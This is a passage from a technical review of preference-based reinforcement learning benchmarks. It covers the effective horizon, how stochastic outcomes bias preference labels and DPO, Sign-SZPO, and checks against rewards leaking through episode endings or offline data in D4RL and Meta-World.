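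Conserva and Rauber varied a grid world in which an agent turns, moves forward and earns rewards in a few states. They compared each measure with the regret of a near-optimal algorithm tuned for each version. When they made the agent's actions fail more often, the diameter rose faster than the regret, and the value norm fell because neighbouring states became closer in value. When they added states, the diameter rose roughly linearly, while the regret rose faster. None of the measures tracked regret in every case.

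Conserva and Rauber also built a benchmark of 80 MDPs, 20 for each of four settings, chosen to vary in diameter and value norm. In the two settings without resets, UCRL2 had lower average regret than PSRL, the reverse of what Osband and colleagues found on RiverSwim and random MDPs. But each run had a ten-minute limit, and PSRL often ran out of time before completing a quarter of its 500,000 steps. The reversal may therefore reflect computing time more than the choice of MDPs.

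### The effective horizon

Researchers can compute these measures for small MDPs, but popular benchmarks have far more states. To find out which mathematical properties predict success on such benchmarks, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic MDPs. They used a program that visits every reachable state and records the reward and next state for every action. The dataset covers 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video-game benchmark and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. The MDPs have from tens to tens of millions of states, 3 to 18 actions and 10 to 200 steps per episode. Laidlaw and colleagues shortened some episodes to keep the number of states manageable.

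Their own measure, the effective horizon, comes from a simple planning algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP):

1. Try every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this $m$ times and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, then repeat the procedure for the next step.

With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, GORP uses $T^2 A^k m$ steps in total, which equals $T^2 A^H$ if

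$$H = k + \log_A m.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with $10^{25}$ for trying every action sequence. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed fewer than 1.5 million steps, so the 180 million bound is still more than 100 times too high.

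Three examples from Laidlaw and colleagues show the difference between sparse and delayed rewards. If only one exact sequence of $T$ actions earns any reward, the effective horizon is about $T$. If every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon hardly depends on $T$. It stays equally low when all the points arrive at the end of the episode, because random play after a correct action still leads to a higher total on average than random play after a wrong one. By this measure, a single score at the end adds little difficulty as long as partial success counts. The Branching task in *DERAIL* is hard because a single wrong choice among ten leaves the agent with no reward.

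Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO and DQN for five million steps on each MDP. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of them and DQN in 117. The table shows the rank correlation between the number of steps each theory predicts and the number the algorithm needed, for the MDPs it solved.

| Basis of the prediction | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All possible action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
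| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Number of steps ahead that matter, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Steps needed by the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, so a smaller random MDP is not necessarily easier than a game. The formula based on states ranked the environments badly, although its predictions for PPO were closer to the actual number of steps, with a typical error of a factor of 20 compared with 31 for the effective horizon.

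In 104 of the 155 MDPs, an agent could act optimally by choosing whichever action would be best if it acted at random afterwards. PPO solved 77% of these MDPs and 29% of the rest. Random MDPs with evenly spread transitions nearly have this property too, because little besides the immediate reward affects which action is best. A random MDP can therefore share an important property with a video game, even though the two look very different.

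The effective horizon was less accurate at predicting learning time when Laidlaw and colleagues modified rewards to speed up learning. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. This is a concern for PbRL because the agent learns from a fitted reward, which may also differ from the original. The measure also does not account for generalisation between similar states, and it requires a finite set of actions, which excludes robots with continuous motor torques.

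### Deterministic benchmarks

Many standard benchmarks contain little randomness, whereas real robots slip and real users are unpredictable. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the usual Atari games are deterministic after a random choice among 30 starting states. The DeepMind Control Suite, from which B-Pref takes its walking tasks, uses a physics engine that is deterministic once the starting state is fixed.

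Moderate randomness may not change much for reinforcement learning with numeric rewards. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gave every BRIDGE environment a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the environments, choosing the best action as if all later actions would be random still achieved at least 95% of the optimal return. In the same paper, SQIRL, a version of GORP that replaces GORP's averages with neural-network predictions, succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none where both failed.

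Preference labels add a difficulty that these experiments do not cover, because a teacher who watches an episode does not see what else could have happened.

### A risky action and a safe one

Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. A risky action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for a mean of 6. A safe action always gives 7. An oracle teacher, which always prefers the higher return, prefers the risky episode 60% of the time, although the safe action is better on average. More labels make this mistake more likely. A majority vote over 101 independent comparisons favours the risky action about 98% of the time.

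Less decisive teachers can do better. The table uses the logistic and linear teachers from the experiments in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where a higher temperature $c$ means noisier labels. The linear teacher's labels stop being noisy at a gap of 10.

| Teacher | Chance of preferring the risky episode |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.60 |
| Logistic, $c = 1$ | 0.57 |
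| Logistic, $c = 2$ | 0.50 |
| Logistic, $c = 5$ | 0.47 |
| Linear | 0.45 |

An oracle's labels depend only on how often the risky action wins. The linear teacher's labels also depend on the size of each win or loss, and the loss of 7 outweighs the more frequent win of 3. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) shows that a linear teacher's average preference always favors the policy with the higher expected return.

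The error can also go the other way. In an example from Zhang and Ying, one action pays 5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and another always pays 1. Both have a mean of 1, but an oracle comparing them rejects the gamble 80% of the time. If a policy replaces the gamble, however rarely, with a third action that always pays 2, its mean rises above 1. But it must do so more than three-eighths of the time before the oracle prefers its episodes to the sure 1 in most comparisons.

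Comparing groups of episodes helps. If the teacher compares the average of two risky episodes with the average of two safe ones, the risky pair wins only when both gambles succeed, which happens 36% of the time. Zhang and Ying prove that larger groups reduce the worst-case error, but they acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average of many episodes accurately.

A teacher could also judge the decision instead of its result. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lottery ticket, which is usually a bad purchase even if it wins. It proposes that preferences depend on the sum of the suboptimality gaps in a segment. In the earlier example, this sum is 1 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, whatever the outcome, so a noiseless teacher always prefers the safe action. To judge this way,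 the teacher has to know the odds. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their instructions, but they collected human preferences only for a deterministic task. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) builds on the same idea and also records which policy produced each trajectory.

### When a reward model avoids the error

A reward model that assigns rewards to outcomes can correct the teacher's apparent preference for the risky action. Suppose it learns from the labels that a win is worth 10, a loss 0 and the safe result 7. The agent tries the risky action many times during training, so its average reward of 6 reflects how often that action wins. It therefore learns to prefer the safe action.

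This fails if the reward model's input doesn't include the outcome. Many reward models take only the current state and action as input. If the gamble resolves within one step, the model receives the same input for a win and a loss, so it can only fit the 60% preference for the risky action. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it then gives the risky action a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the safe one. If the result appears in the next state and the segment includes that state, the model can reward the two outcomes differently.

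The labels must also show how far apart the outcomes are. An oracle's labels give only their order, as Knox and colleagues prove with an example similar to this one. Rewards of 10, 7 and 0 for winning, playing safe and losing produce the same oracle labels as rewards of 10, 7 and 6. But a risky action that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses has a mean reward of 6 with the first set and 8.4 with the second, so playing safe is better with the first set and the risky action is better with the second.

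When outcomes are random, faultless labels are not an ideal test condition, because the teacher's mistakes show how large the gaps between outcomes are. A Bradley-Terry teacher wrongly prefers the safe result to a win 4.7% of the time, and a loss to the safe result 0.09% of the time. Estimating the gaps from these rates takes many labels, because an error that occurs once in about 1,100 comparisons will seldom appear among a few hundred.

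### Why direct methods have more trouble

Without a reward model, DPO also lacks the later training in which the agent would discover how often the gamble fails. Suppose the starting policy chooses each action half the time, and DPO's scaling constant is 0.1. With the oracle's labels, DPO changes the policy $\pi$ until

$$0.1\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\text{risky})}{0.5} - \ln\frac{\pi(\text{safe})}{0.5}\right] = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}.$$

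The odds of choosing the risky action become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy now takes the worse action 98% of the time. A reward model leads to the same mistake if its inputs don't include the outcome, so the advantage of reward models depends on their inputs.

DPO relies on a formula that connects each reward function to its best policy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that this connection is no longer linear in a general MDP, so DPO does not extend directly to that setting. The paper derives a version based on how often the policy visits each state and action, but it assumes deterministic transitions.

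*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports results for DPO in two environments. In a grid world where the agent slipped 10% of the time, DPO failed badly because the same action in the same state earned different rewards depending on whether it slipped. In a job-search problem where the only random event was a 5% chance of being laid off, DPO did much better but levelled off short of the optimum. A competing method that fitted a reward model recovered quickly once segments were three steps long. However, it also received the true transition probabilities, which few practical learners have, so its advantage did not come from the reward model alone.

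### Sign-SZPO and unknown link functions

Zhang and Ying designed Sign-SZPO for cases in which nobody knows the link function, the rule that turns a gap in return into a probability of preference. Most PbRL methods assume the logistic rule of the Bradley-Terry model. Sign-SZPO uses only the direction of the preference:

1. Make a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Run the original and the changed policy, and ask the teacher which did better.
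3. Repeat the comparison and take a majority vote.
4. Move the parameters towards the change if the changed policy won, and away from it otherwise.

Zhang and Ying prove that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it, up to some remaining error. Part of this error comes from comparing random outcomes, as in the risky-action example. Comparing larger groups of episodes can reduce that part, but more votes cannot remove it.

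The method was tested on a 5 × 5 grid with random transitions. The agent starts in the centre and takes 10 steps. Half the time, the environment replaces the agent's chosen action with one drawn from a distribution specific to that square. The baselines were DPO, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, a reward model trained with PPO, and ZPG, an earlier method by the same researchers that uses the assumed link function to estimate the size of each gap between the compared options. All four assumed a logistic teacher.

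When the simulated teachers were logistic, Sign-SZPO came close to the best baselines without being given the teachers' rule. When they were linear, DPO and the reward-model method ended with much worse policies, while ZPG reached a similar final return to Sign-SZPO but learned more slowly. The linear test is hard for the baselines because their assumption about the teachers is wrong, but it is also easier for Sign-SZPO in one respect, because linear teachers do not produce the risky-action error.

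Zhang and Ying also used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with episodes of 1,000 steps. The table shows the average final return over 50 runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| DPO with new comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
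| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

Sign-SZPO lost only about 50 points on each robot when the teacher changed, while ZPG lost 388 and 248. However, these tasks are a weak test of random transitions because, as Zhang and Ying note, their physics is mainly deterministic. The runs also used far more feedback than Christiano and colleagues, who collected 700 human labels per task. In each run, 101 simulated teachers judged each of 1,000 pairs of episodes, for about 101,000 labels.

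The reward-model baseline ended with a worse policy than it started with. Zhang and Ying found that its predicted reward kept rising but its true reward did not. But this baseline collected all its labels before training the policy, a procedure that had already caused problems for Christiano and colleagues. Its low score is therefore not good evidence against reward models that receive new labels during training.

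### Replies and conversations

When a language model writes a reply, each action adds a token to the text. The next state is always the old text plus that token, so transitions are deterministic even if the policy chooses tokens at random. Researchers can also treat the whole reply as a single action, and Knox and colleagues note that the best-known language-model applications compare segments of only one step. Zhang and Ying describe DPO as valid for one-step problems and deterministic MDPs, so a single reply meets its structural condition either way.

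In a conversation, the user writes part of the next state. The user may respond to the same message from the model with thanks, a correction or a change of subject. Results from a web search or another tool can be just as unpredictable.

Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request. If the assistant guesses what the user means, it has a 60% chance of giving a perfect answer, worth 10, and otherwise gives a useless one, worth 0. If it asks a question first, it always gives a good but slower answer, worth 7. Asking is better on average (7 versus 6), but a judge who compares finished conversations and always picks the better outcome will prefer the guess 60% of the time, and DPO trained on those labels will teach the assistant to guess. A simulated user with one fixed goal and one fixed answer to each message would hide this error, because the same guess would always succeed or always fail.

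## Control benchmarks that can be solved without learning the reward

Simulated robots are closer to practical use than random MDPs, but on some robot benchmarks an agent can score well with a reward model that has learned nothing from the teacher. This can happen when episodes end as soon as the robot fails, or when the recorded data already show good behaviour. Researchers check for this by training an agent on a worthless reward, such as zero at every step, instead of the true one.

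### Episodes that end on failure

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible. In the usual version, the episode ends when it falls. Suppose a reward model gives the same reward $c$ at every step. An episode of $L$ steps then has a return of

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{L-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^L}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a constant reward of $c = 1$ per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return is 63 for an episode of 100 steps and 100 for one of 1,000 steps. The agent therefore learns to stay upright, even though the reward model gives hopping no more reward than lying on the ground. With $c = -1$, the returns are −63 and −100, so the agent does best by falling over immediately.

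The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of algorithms that learn from human data, notes that a learner can solve two popular tasks, CartPole and MountainCar, by getting only the sign of the reward right. CartPole gives a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, and MountainCar gives −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. Any constant reward with the right sign therefore ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

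A preference learner may get the sign of the reward right by accident. Freire and colleagues found on their EarlyTerm tasks that comparisons between segments of equal length do not determine the constant, so the sign depends on implementation details. For example, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) rescaled all learned rewards to lie between 0 and 1 before training the policy. This is harmless when every episode has the same length, but on a task that ends with a fall it would encourage survival whatever the labels were. The imitation documentation cites a more extreme case from Kostrikov and colleagues, in which GAIL, an algorithm that learns from demonstrations, reached a third of expert performance without any demonstrations.

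### Fixed-length episodes

The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley developed seals, the Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications, to avoid such leaks. Besides small diagnostic tasks, it contains "renovated" versions of standard benchmarks, including robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. These versions leave out hints about the reward, such as the end of an episode or a score in the agent's observations. When episodes have a fixed length, a fallen robot stays on the ground until time runs out, and a constant reward gives every policy the same return. The agent then has no incentive to stay upright unless the reward model rewards it.

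By default, the imitation library raises an error if a user trains its version of Christiano and colleagues' method on episodes of variable length. Users can turn this check off, and the documentation includes some acceptable reasons for doing so. For example, if a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube without falling over, ending the episode when it falls reveals only a small part of the task. Even then, according to the documentation, testers should disclose that the episode's ending leaks information about the reward.

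Fixed-length episodes slow training because they continue after the agent's actions have stopped mattering. They can also be less realistic. When a real robot falls, someone has to pick it up, so the engineers learn about falls without asking a teacher. A task that ends with a fall may therefore resemble practical use but still be a poor test of what an agent learns from preferences.

### Replacing the true reward in D4RL

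In offline PbRL, an agent can also do well by copying the recordings, even if all episodes have the same length. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for this problem in D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded data. They trained agents on 17 datasets in three ways: with the true reward, with every reward replaced by the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero.

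The table shows some of their results for one offline algorithm, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three runs. "Random" datasets come from random actions, "medium" datasets from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" datasets from what an agent did while training to that level. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot, and in Maze2D a ball has to reach a goal in a maze.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
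|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 1045.6 | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On Hopper-medium-replay, the agent did slightly better with the average reward than with the true one. On HalfCheetah-medium, it lost less than 3%. In the maze, the agent did worse with either worthless reward than it would have by acting randomly. The maze recordings show the ball travelling between randomly chosen points, so copying them does not take the ball to any particular goal.

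The way AWR works explains these results. It trains the policy $\pi$ to imitate the recorded actions, but gives each action a weight:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

$R(s,a)$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how much the weights differ. If all rewards are zero, $R$ and $V$ are zero too, every weight is 1, and AWR copies the data, which is called behavioural cloning.

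A constant positive reward has the same effect if all recordings have the same length, but not if some end early. Suppose the reward is 1 per step and a state occurs in two recordings, one with 10 steps left and the other with 20. Without discounting, the average return from that state is 15. With $\beta = 5$, the weights are $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and $e^{1} \approx 2.72$, so AWR imitates the action from the longer recording about seven times as strongly.

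Comparing the zero reward with the average reward therefore helps separate the effect of copying the dataset's actions from the effect of information leaked by early endings. The average reward scored higher than the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, where falls end the episode, but on only three of the five HalfCheetah datasets, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Hopper-random is the clearest example, because copying random actions is nearly useless there (29.1), yet a constant reward matched the true reward.

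Shin and colleagues also trained reward models on preference labels computed from the true reward, choosing the pairs in several ways. The next table scales their scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100.

| Dataset | Better of average and zero reward | Rewards learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 104 | 89 to 94 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 97 | 94 to 103 |
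| Maze2D-medium | −11 | 44 to 86 |

On Hopper-medium, the agent scored 94 with the learned reward but would have done better with a constant reward, as the middle column shows. The high score is therefore weak evidence that preference learning worked. The lower scores in the maze are much better evidence that the reward models learned something.

### Problems with the degradation percentage

To decide which datasets need a reward, Shin and colleagues calculated a degradation percentage from the scores with the true reward ($T$), the average reward ($A$) and zero reward ($Z$), and the score in a column labelled "random" ($R$):

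$$D = 100 \times \frac{\max\big(T - \max(A, Z, R),\, 0\big)}{T - \min(A, Z, R)}.$$

For Maze2D-medium, the best alternative to the true reward scores 44.8 and the worst scores 30.5, so $D = 100 \times 89.8/104.1 \approx 86.3\%$. For HalfCheetah-medium, $D = 100 \times 111.6/4381.8 \approx 2.5\%$. For Hopper-medium-replay, $D$ is 0% because training on the average reward did better than training on the true one.

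The paper does not define $R$, but $R$ is the same for all datasets of a given robot and for all four offline algorithms tested, so it is presumably the score of a policy that acts at random. A very low $R$ makes the denominator larger and the percentage smaller.

Shin and colleagues kept the datasets with a degradation above 20%, to leave room for a learned reward to improve on a worthless one. Five of the 17 datasets qualified, two of them narrowly or doubtfully:

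- HalfCheetah-random has a listed degradation of 20.0%, but the printed scores give 19.98%, just below the threshold. The paper's appendix uses a different formula, which divides by the size of $T$ alone. With that formula, the same scores would give 539%.
- Kitchen-complete, in which a robot arm operates kitchen appliances, has a listed degradation of 25%. Its printed scores are 0.3 with the true reward and 0.3 with zero reward, which gives 0%. Rounding could explain the difference, since unrounded scores of 0.333 and 0.250 would give 25%.

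For a related dataset, Kitchen-mixed, the table lists 16.7%, but the formula gives zero because the score was 0.5 with the average reward and 0.3 with the true reward. Rounding cannot explain the difference, which suggests an error in the table, though the dataset did not qualify in any case.

Three runs per setting are also too few for a sharp threshold, and the table does not show how much the runs varied. This hardly matters for the maze results, which are far from the threshold, but for HalfCheetah-random a small change in any score could reverse the decision.

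A low percentage can also mean that the algorithm failed to use the true reward. In each cell below, the first number is the score with the true reward, and the second is the better of the scores with average and zero reward. BCQ, BEAR and CQL are other offline algorithms.

| Dataset | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 4138 / 3935 | 3400 / 3185 | 4998 / 4283 | 5603 / 1145 |
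| Hopper-medium-replay | 1046 / 1127 | 1188 / 1082 | 1262 / 1311 | 2484 / 1970 |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 / 34.5 | 106.6 / 28.5 | 18.6 / 29.8 | 107.9 / 34.3 |

On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, AWR seems not to need a reward, but CQL lost about 80% of its score without one. BEAR scored higher in the maze with a worthless reward than with the true one, but only because it never learned the task, and even its higher score is below the 44.8 of a random policy. Whether a score depends on the reward is therefore determined by both the dataset and the algorithm, so a tester who changes the algorithm has to repeat the check.

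The same caution applies to Shin and colleagues' claim that agents trained on expert recordings do not need a reward. AWR's scores on HalfCheetah-expert are weak evidence because AWR reached only 468 with the true reward, far less than on the medium data. BEAR's scores are more convincing because it reached 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero reward.

### Tasks the recordings do not show

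Shin and colleagues also designed new tasks in which the teacher wants something that the recorded agent was not trying to do. In one, the ball has to reach its goal in the maze without crossing a forbidden region in the middle. After 25 comparisons, the agent took a detour around the region. In an open maze, they used recordings of movements between random points to teach the agent to circle the maze in either direction, stay near the top, or trace a 2 or a Z. None of the recordings contains a complete anticlockwise circle, so the agent had to combine parts of different recordings.

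For a third group of tasks, they recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions in a modified CartPole. Every episode lasted 200 steps, even if the pole fell or the cart left the visible track, so early endings could not leak information about the reward. They used the same recordings to train three agents: one to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it counterclockwise. The table shows how many of the 200 steps had the desired behaviour.

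| Desired behaviour | In the recordings | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

A constant reward would train the same policy for both directions of spin, so opposite goals on the same data are a strong test of whether the labels matter. The researchers report no scores for worthless rewards on these tasks, but AWR with zero rewards copies the data, so the middle column gives a rough idea of those scores. The two spinning tasks are nearly mirror images, so the gap between 128 and 190 suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. The evidence for the maze tasks is mainly pictures of the agent's paths.

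In a pilot study, six people each compared 100 randomly chosen pairs of segments to teach the agent a goal in Maze2D-medium, and the researchers trained reward models on 15 comparisons per person. When those 15 were chosen at random, the average score was 119.8, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and at most 34.5 for a worthless one. When the researchers pooled everyone's comparisons before choosing 15 at random, the score was slightly higher, at 122.5. But pooling lowered the score for two of the four other ways of choosing comparisons, in one case from an average of 116.8 to 103.6. All six also taught the agent to circle the open maze.

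Agents trained on worthless rewards fail in this maze, so the study is good evidence that the method succeeded because of the human labels. But the researchers gave the participants their goals, and it is easy to see whether a ball is approaching a point in a maze. The study does not show how well the method works when people have to judge complicated behaviour for themselves.

### Why wrong rewards can work

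Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* why some agents trained with a wrong reward do much better than the behaviour in their training data. Copying that behaviour cannot explain the improvement. A constant positive reward cannot explain it either, because the effect also occurs with negated rewards, which should make falling over attractive.

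Their explanation starts from the "pessimism" of offline algorithms. An offline agent cannot try out actions that are missing from its recordings, so many algorithms assume that such actions turn out badly. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a problem with a constraint:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c} \le 0.$$

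Here $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the expected return under the possibly wrong reward $\tilde r$. The cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 if the action never occurs in that state in the data and 0 if it does. The constraint therefore requires the agent to stay within recorded behaviour for the whole episode, and the reward only matters for choosing among the policies that do so. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. If all the policies that satisfy the constraint are good, the agent does well with any reward.

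A small grid containing a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1, illustrates this. Recordings that touch the lava stop at once, and the others continue until the time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The offline algorithm lowers its estimate of each action's value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is how often the data contains that action in that state. It also gives recordings that stop early the lowest possible value. An agent trained with this algorithm reached the key when the rewards were zero, random or negated, while an agent that copied the recordings failed.

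A pessimistic agent can tolerate wrong rewards on two common kinds of data. If an optimal policy made the recordings, the agent only needs to stay close to them. If failures end recordings early, longer recordings tend to be better, which Li and colleagues call length bias. In Hopper-medium, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length.

To test the theory, the team trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. On the D4RL walking tasks, which include the two-legged robot Walker2D, the results depended on the data:

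| Recordings | Result with wrong rewards |
|---|---|
| Hopper-random, Hopper-medium and Walker2D-medium (strong length bias) | Two algorithms with proven pessimism generally did well, sometimes better than with the true reward |
| Walker2D-expert and HalfCheetah-expert | All five algorithms reached expert level |
| Hopper-medium-replay and Walker2D-medium-replay (varied behaviour) | Generally worse than with the true reward |
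| Other HalfCheetah data (all recordings equally long) | In most cases, at best about as good as copying |

When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they removed the final step from each Hopper and Walker2D recording that ended in a fall. This probably contributed to these results, because falling then lies outside the data and a pessimistic agent avoids what the data doesn't cover. A tester who leaves those steps in may get different results, especially with negated rewards.

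The theory also explains why more varied data can make a better test. When the recordings include many ways to stay upright, pessimism alone does not determine which one the agent should choose, so the reward matters more.

Such biases may be realistic. Li and colleagues point out that in robotics and healthcare, qualified people usually collect the data or step in before something goes wrong. A hospital's records might therefore be enough to train a cautious agent even with a poor reward. But a benchmark built from them could not show which method learns rewards best. It also would not test cases where a user wants something other than what the recorded people did. Li and colleagues warn that if the data favour the wrong behaviour, even a correct reward may not lead to the right behaviour.

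### How LiRE's authors screened their datasets

Choi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most papers on offline PbRL had tested their algorithms on D4RL. They collected new data to test their own method, LiRE, which sorts segments into ranked lists. They trained agents on the true reward and recorded everything the agents did, aiming to stop when the agents succeeded about half the time. The actual success rates when training stopped ranged from 32% to 78%, so the recordings contain both failures and successes.

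They then trained offline agents on each dataset with the true reward and with the three wrong rewards used by Li and colleagues: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the negated true reward. The table shows average success rates in percent over six runs for five of the eight robot-arm tasks. The last column shows the result for an ordinary reward model, trained on 500 preference labels computed from the true reward.

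| Task | True | Zero | Random | Negated | Learned from 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 98.1 |
| Lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 50.5 |
| Dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 50.2 |
| Sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 24.8 |
| Button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 |

The true reward led to much better performance on every dataset, including three with walking and hopping robots and three that mix expert and random behaviour. The screening results apply to most of the later tests because both used the same offline algorithm, IQL.

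The table also shows a failure that some D4RL datasets would have hidden. On Sweep-into, the learned reward did no better than a reward of zero at every step, and on Button-press-topdown it did slightly worse. Too little training was part of the problem, as success rates rose to 36.0% and 32.9%, respectively, with 5,000 passes over the labels instead of 300. On Hopper-medium, an equally uninformative reward model might have scored close to 100% of the true-reward result.

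These tasks come from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Li and colleagues also used Meta-World, but with recordings from a scripted expert, most with added noise. Even with wrong rewards, their pessimistic agents generally did at least as well as an agent that copied the data. The simulator alone therefore does not determine whether a benchmark needs a learned reward.

### Which worthless reward to compare with

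Li and colleagues propose a number for how little the reward matters:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\big(\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\big)}.$$

$\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on the wrong rewards. The resulting estimate is 10 if the worst wrong reward leads to 90% of the best return, and 1 if it leads to a return of zero. The resulting estimate was infinite for Hopper-expert and Walker2D-expert.

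This formula uses the worst of the wrong rewards, while Shin and colleagues compare the true reward with the best alternative, which is more useful for testing PbRL. On Sweep-into, an agent trained on zero rewards reached almost a third of the success rate achieved with the true reward, so an agent trained with a reward model that learned nothing could do the same. The estimated bias is still about 1, which suggests that the reward matters fully, because the negated reward gave almost no successes.

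### Showing that a score depends on the learned reward

A tester can combine these checks into one procedure:

1. **Close the leak through early endings.** Give all episodes the same length, and put any penalty for failure into the hidden reward. If that is impossible, disclose the rule that ends episodes.
2. **Train on worthless rewards.** Use zero, a positive constant, a negative constant, random numbers and the negated true reward. Keep the algorithm, settings and number of runs the same as in the main experiment. The constants reveal leaks through episode length, and zero shows how far copying and pessimism go.
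3. **Add two reference policies.** One copies the recordings and the other acts at random. If the agent trained on the true reward does not clearly beat both, the algorithm is too weak for the test.
4. **Set the required gap in advance.** The true reward should beat the best worthless reward by much more than the variation between runs.
5. **Scramble the labels.** Train the reward model once more after replacing each label with a coin toss. This keeps the network, the rescaling and all other details but removes the teacher's information. Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of labels to test robustness to mistakes, which still leaves much of the information intact.
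6. **Reverse the goal.** Where the task allows it, train on the same recordings with the opposite preferences, as in the windmill tasks. The behaviour should reverse too.

The tester can then report the learned reward's share of the possible improvement:

$$G = \frac{J_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{worthless}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{worthless}}},$$

where $J_{\text{worthless}}$ is the highest score from steps 2, 3 and 5, leaving out the agent trained on the true reward. Using only the three wrong rewards that Choi and colleagues tested, $G$ is 58% for Dial-turn and 0.1% for Sweep-into. As a plain percentage of the true-reward score, Sweep-into would get 31%. On Hopper-medium-replay with AWR, the denominator is negative, so no value of $G$ would mean anything and the tester needs a different dataset.

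## Simulated teachers and the errors they make

An oracle teacher is always consistent, but people get distracted, contradict themselves and sometimes refuse to choose. B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, therefore includes SimTeacher, a program that can add five human behaviours to an oracle teacher: skipping a question, declaring a tie, choosing with some randomness, favouring recent events and making mistakes.

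### How SimTeacher chooses a label

SimTeacher adds up the ground-truth rewards in each of the two segments and then works through four steps:

1. If both sums are below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it gives no label, like a person who sees nothing worthwhile in either clip.
2. If the sums differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks a segment at random, using the probability below.
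4. With probability $\epsilon$, it reverses that choice.

For segments of $H$ steps, the probability in step 3 is

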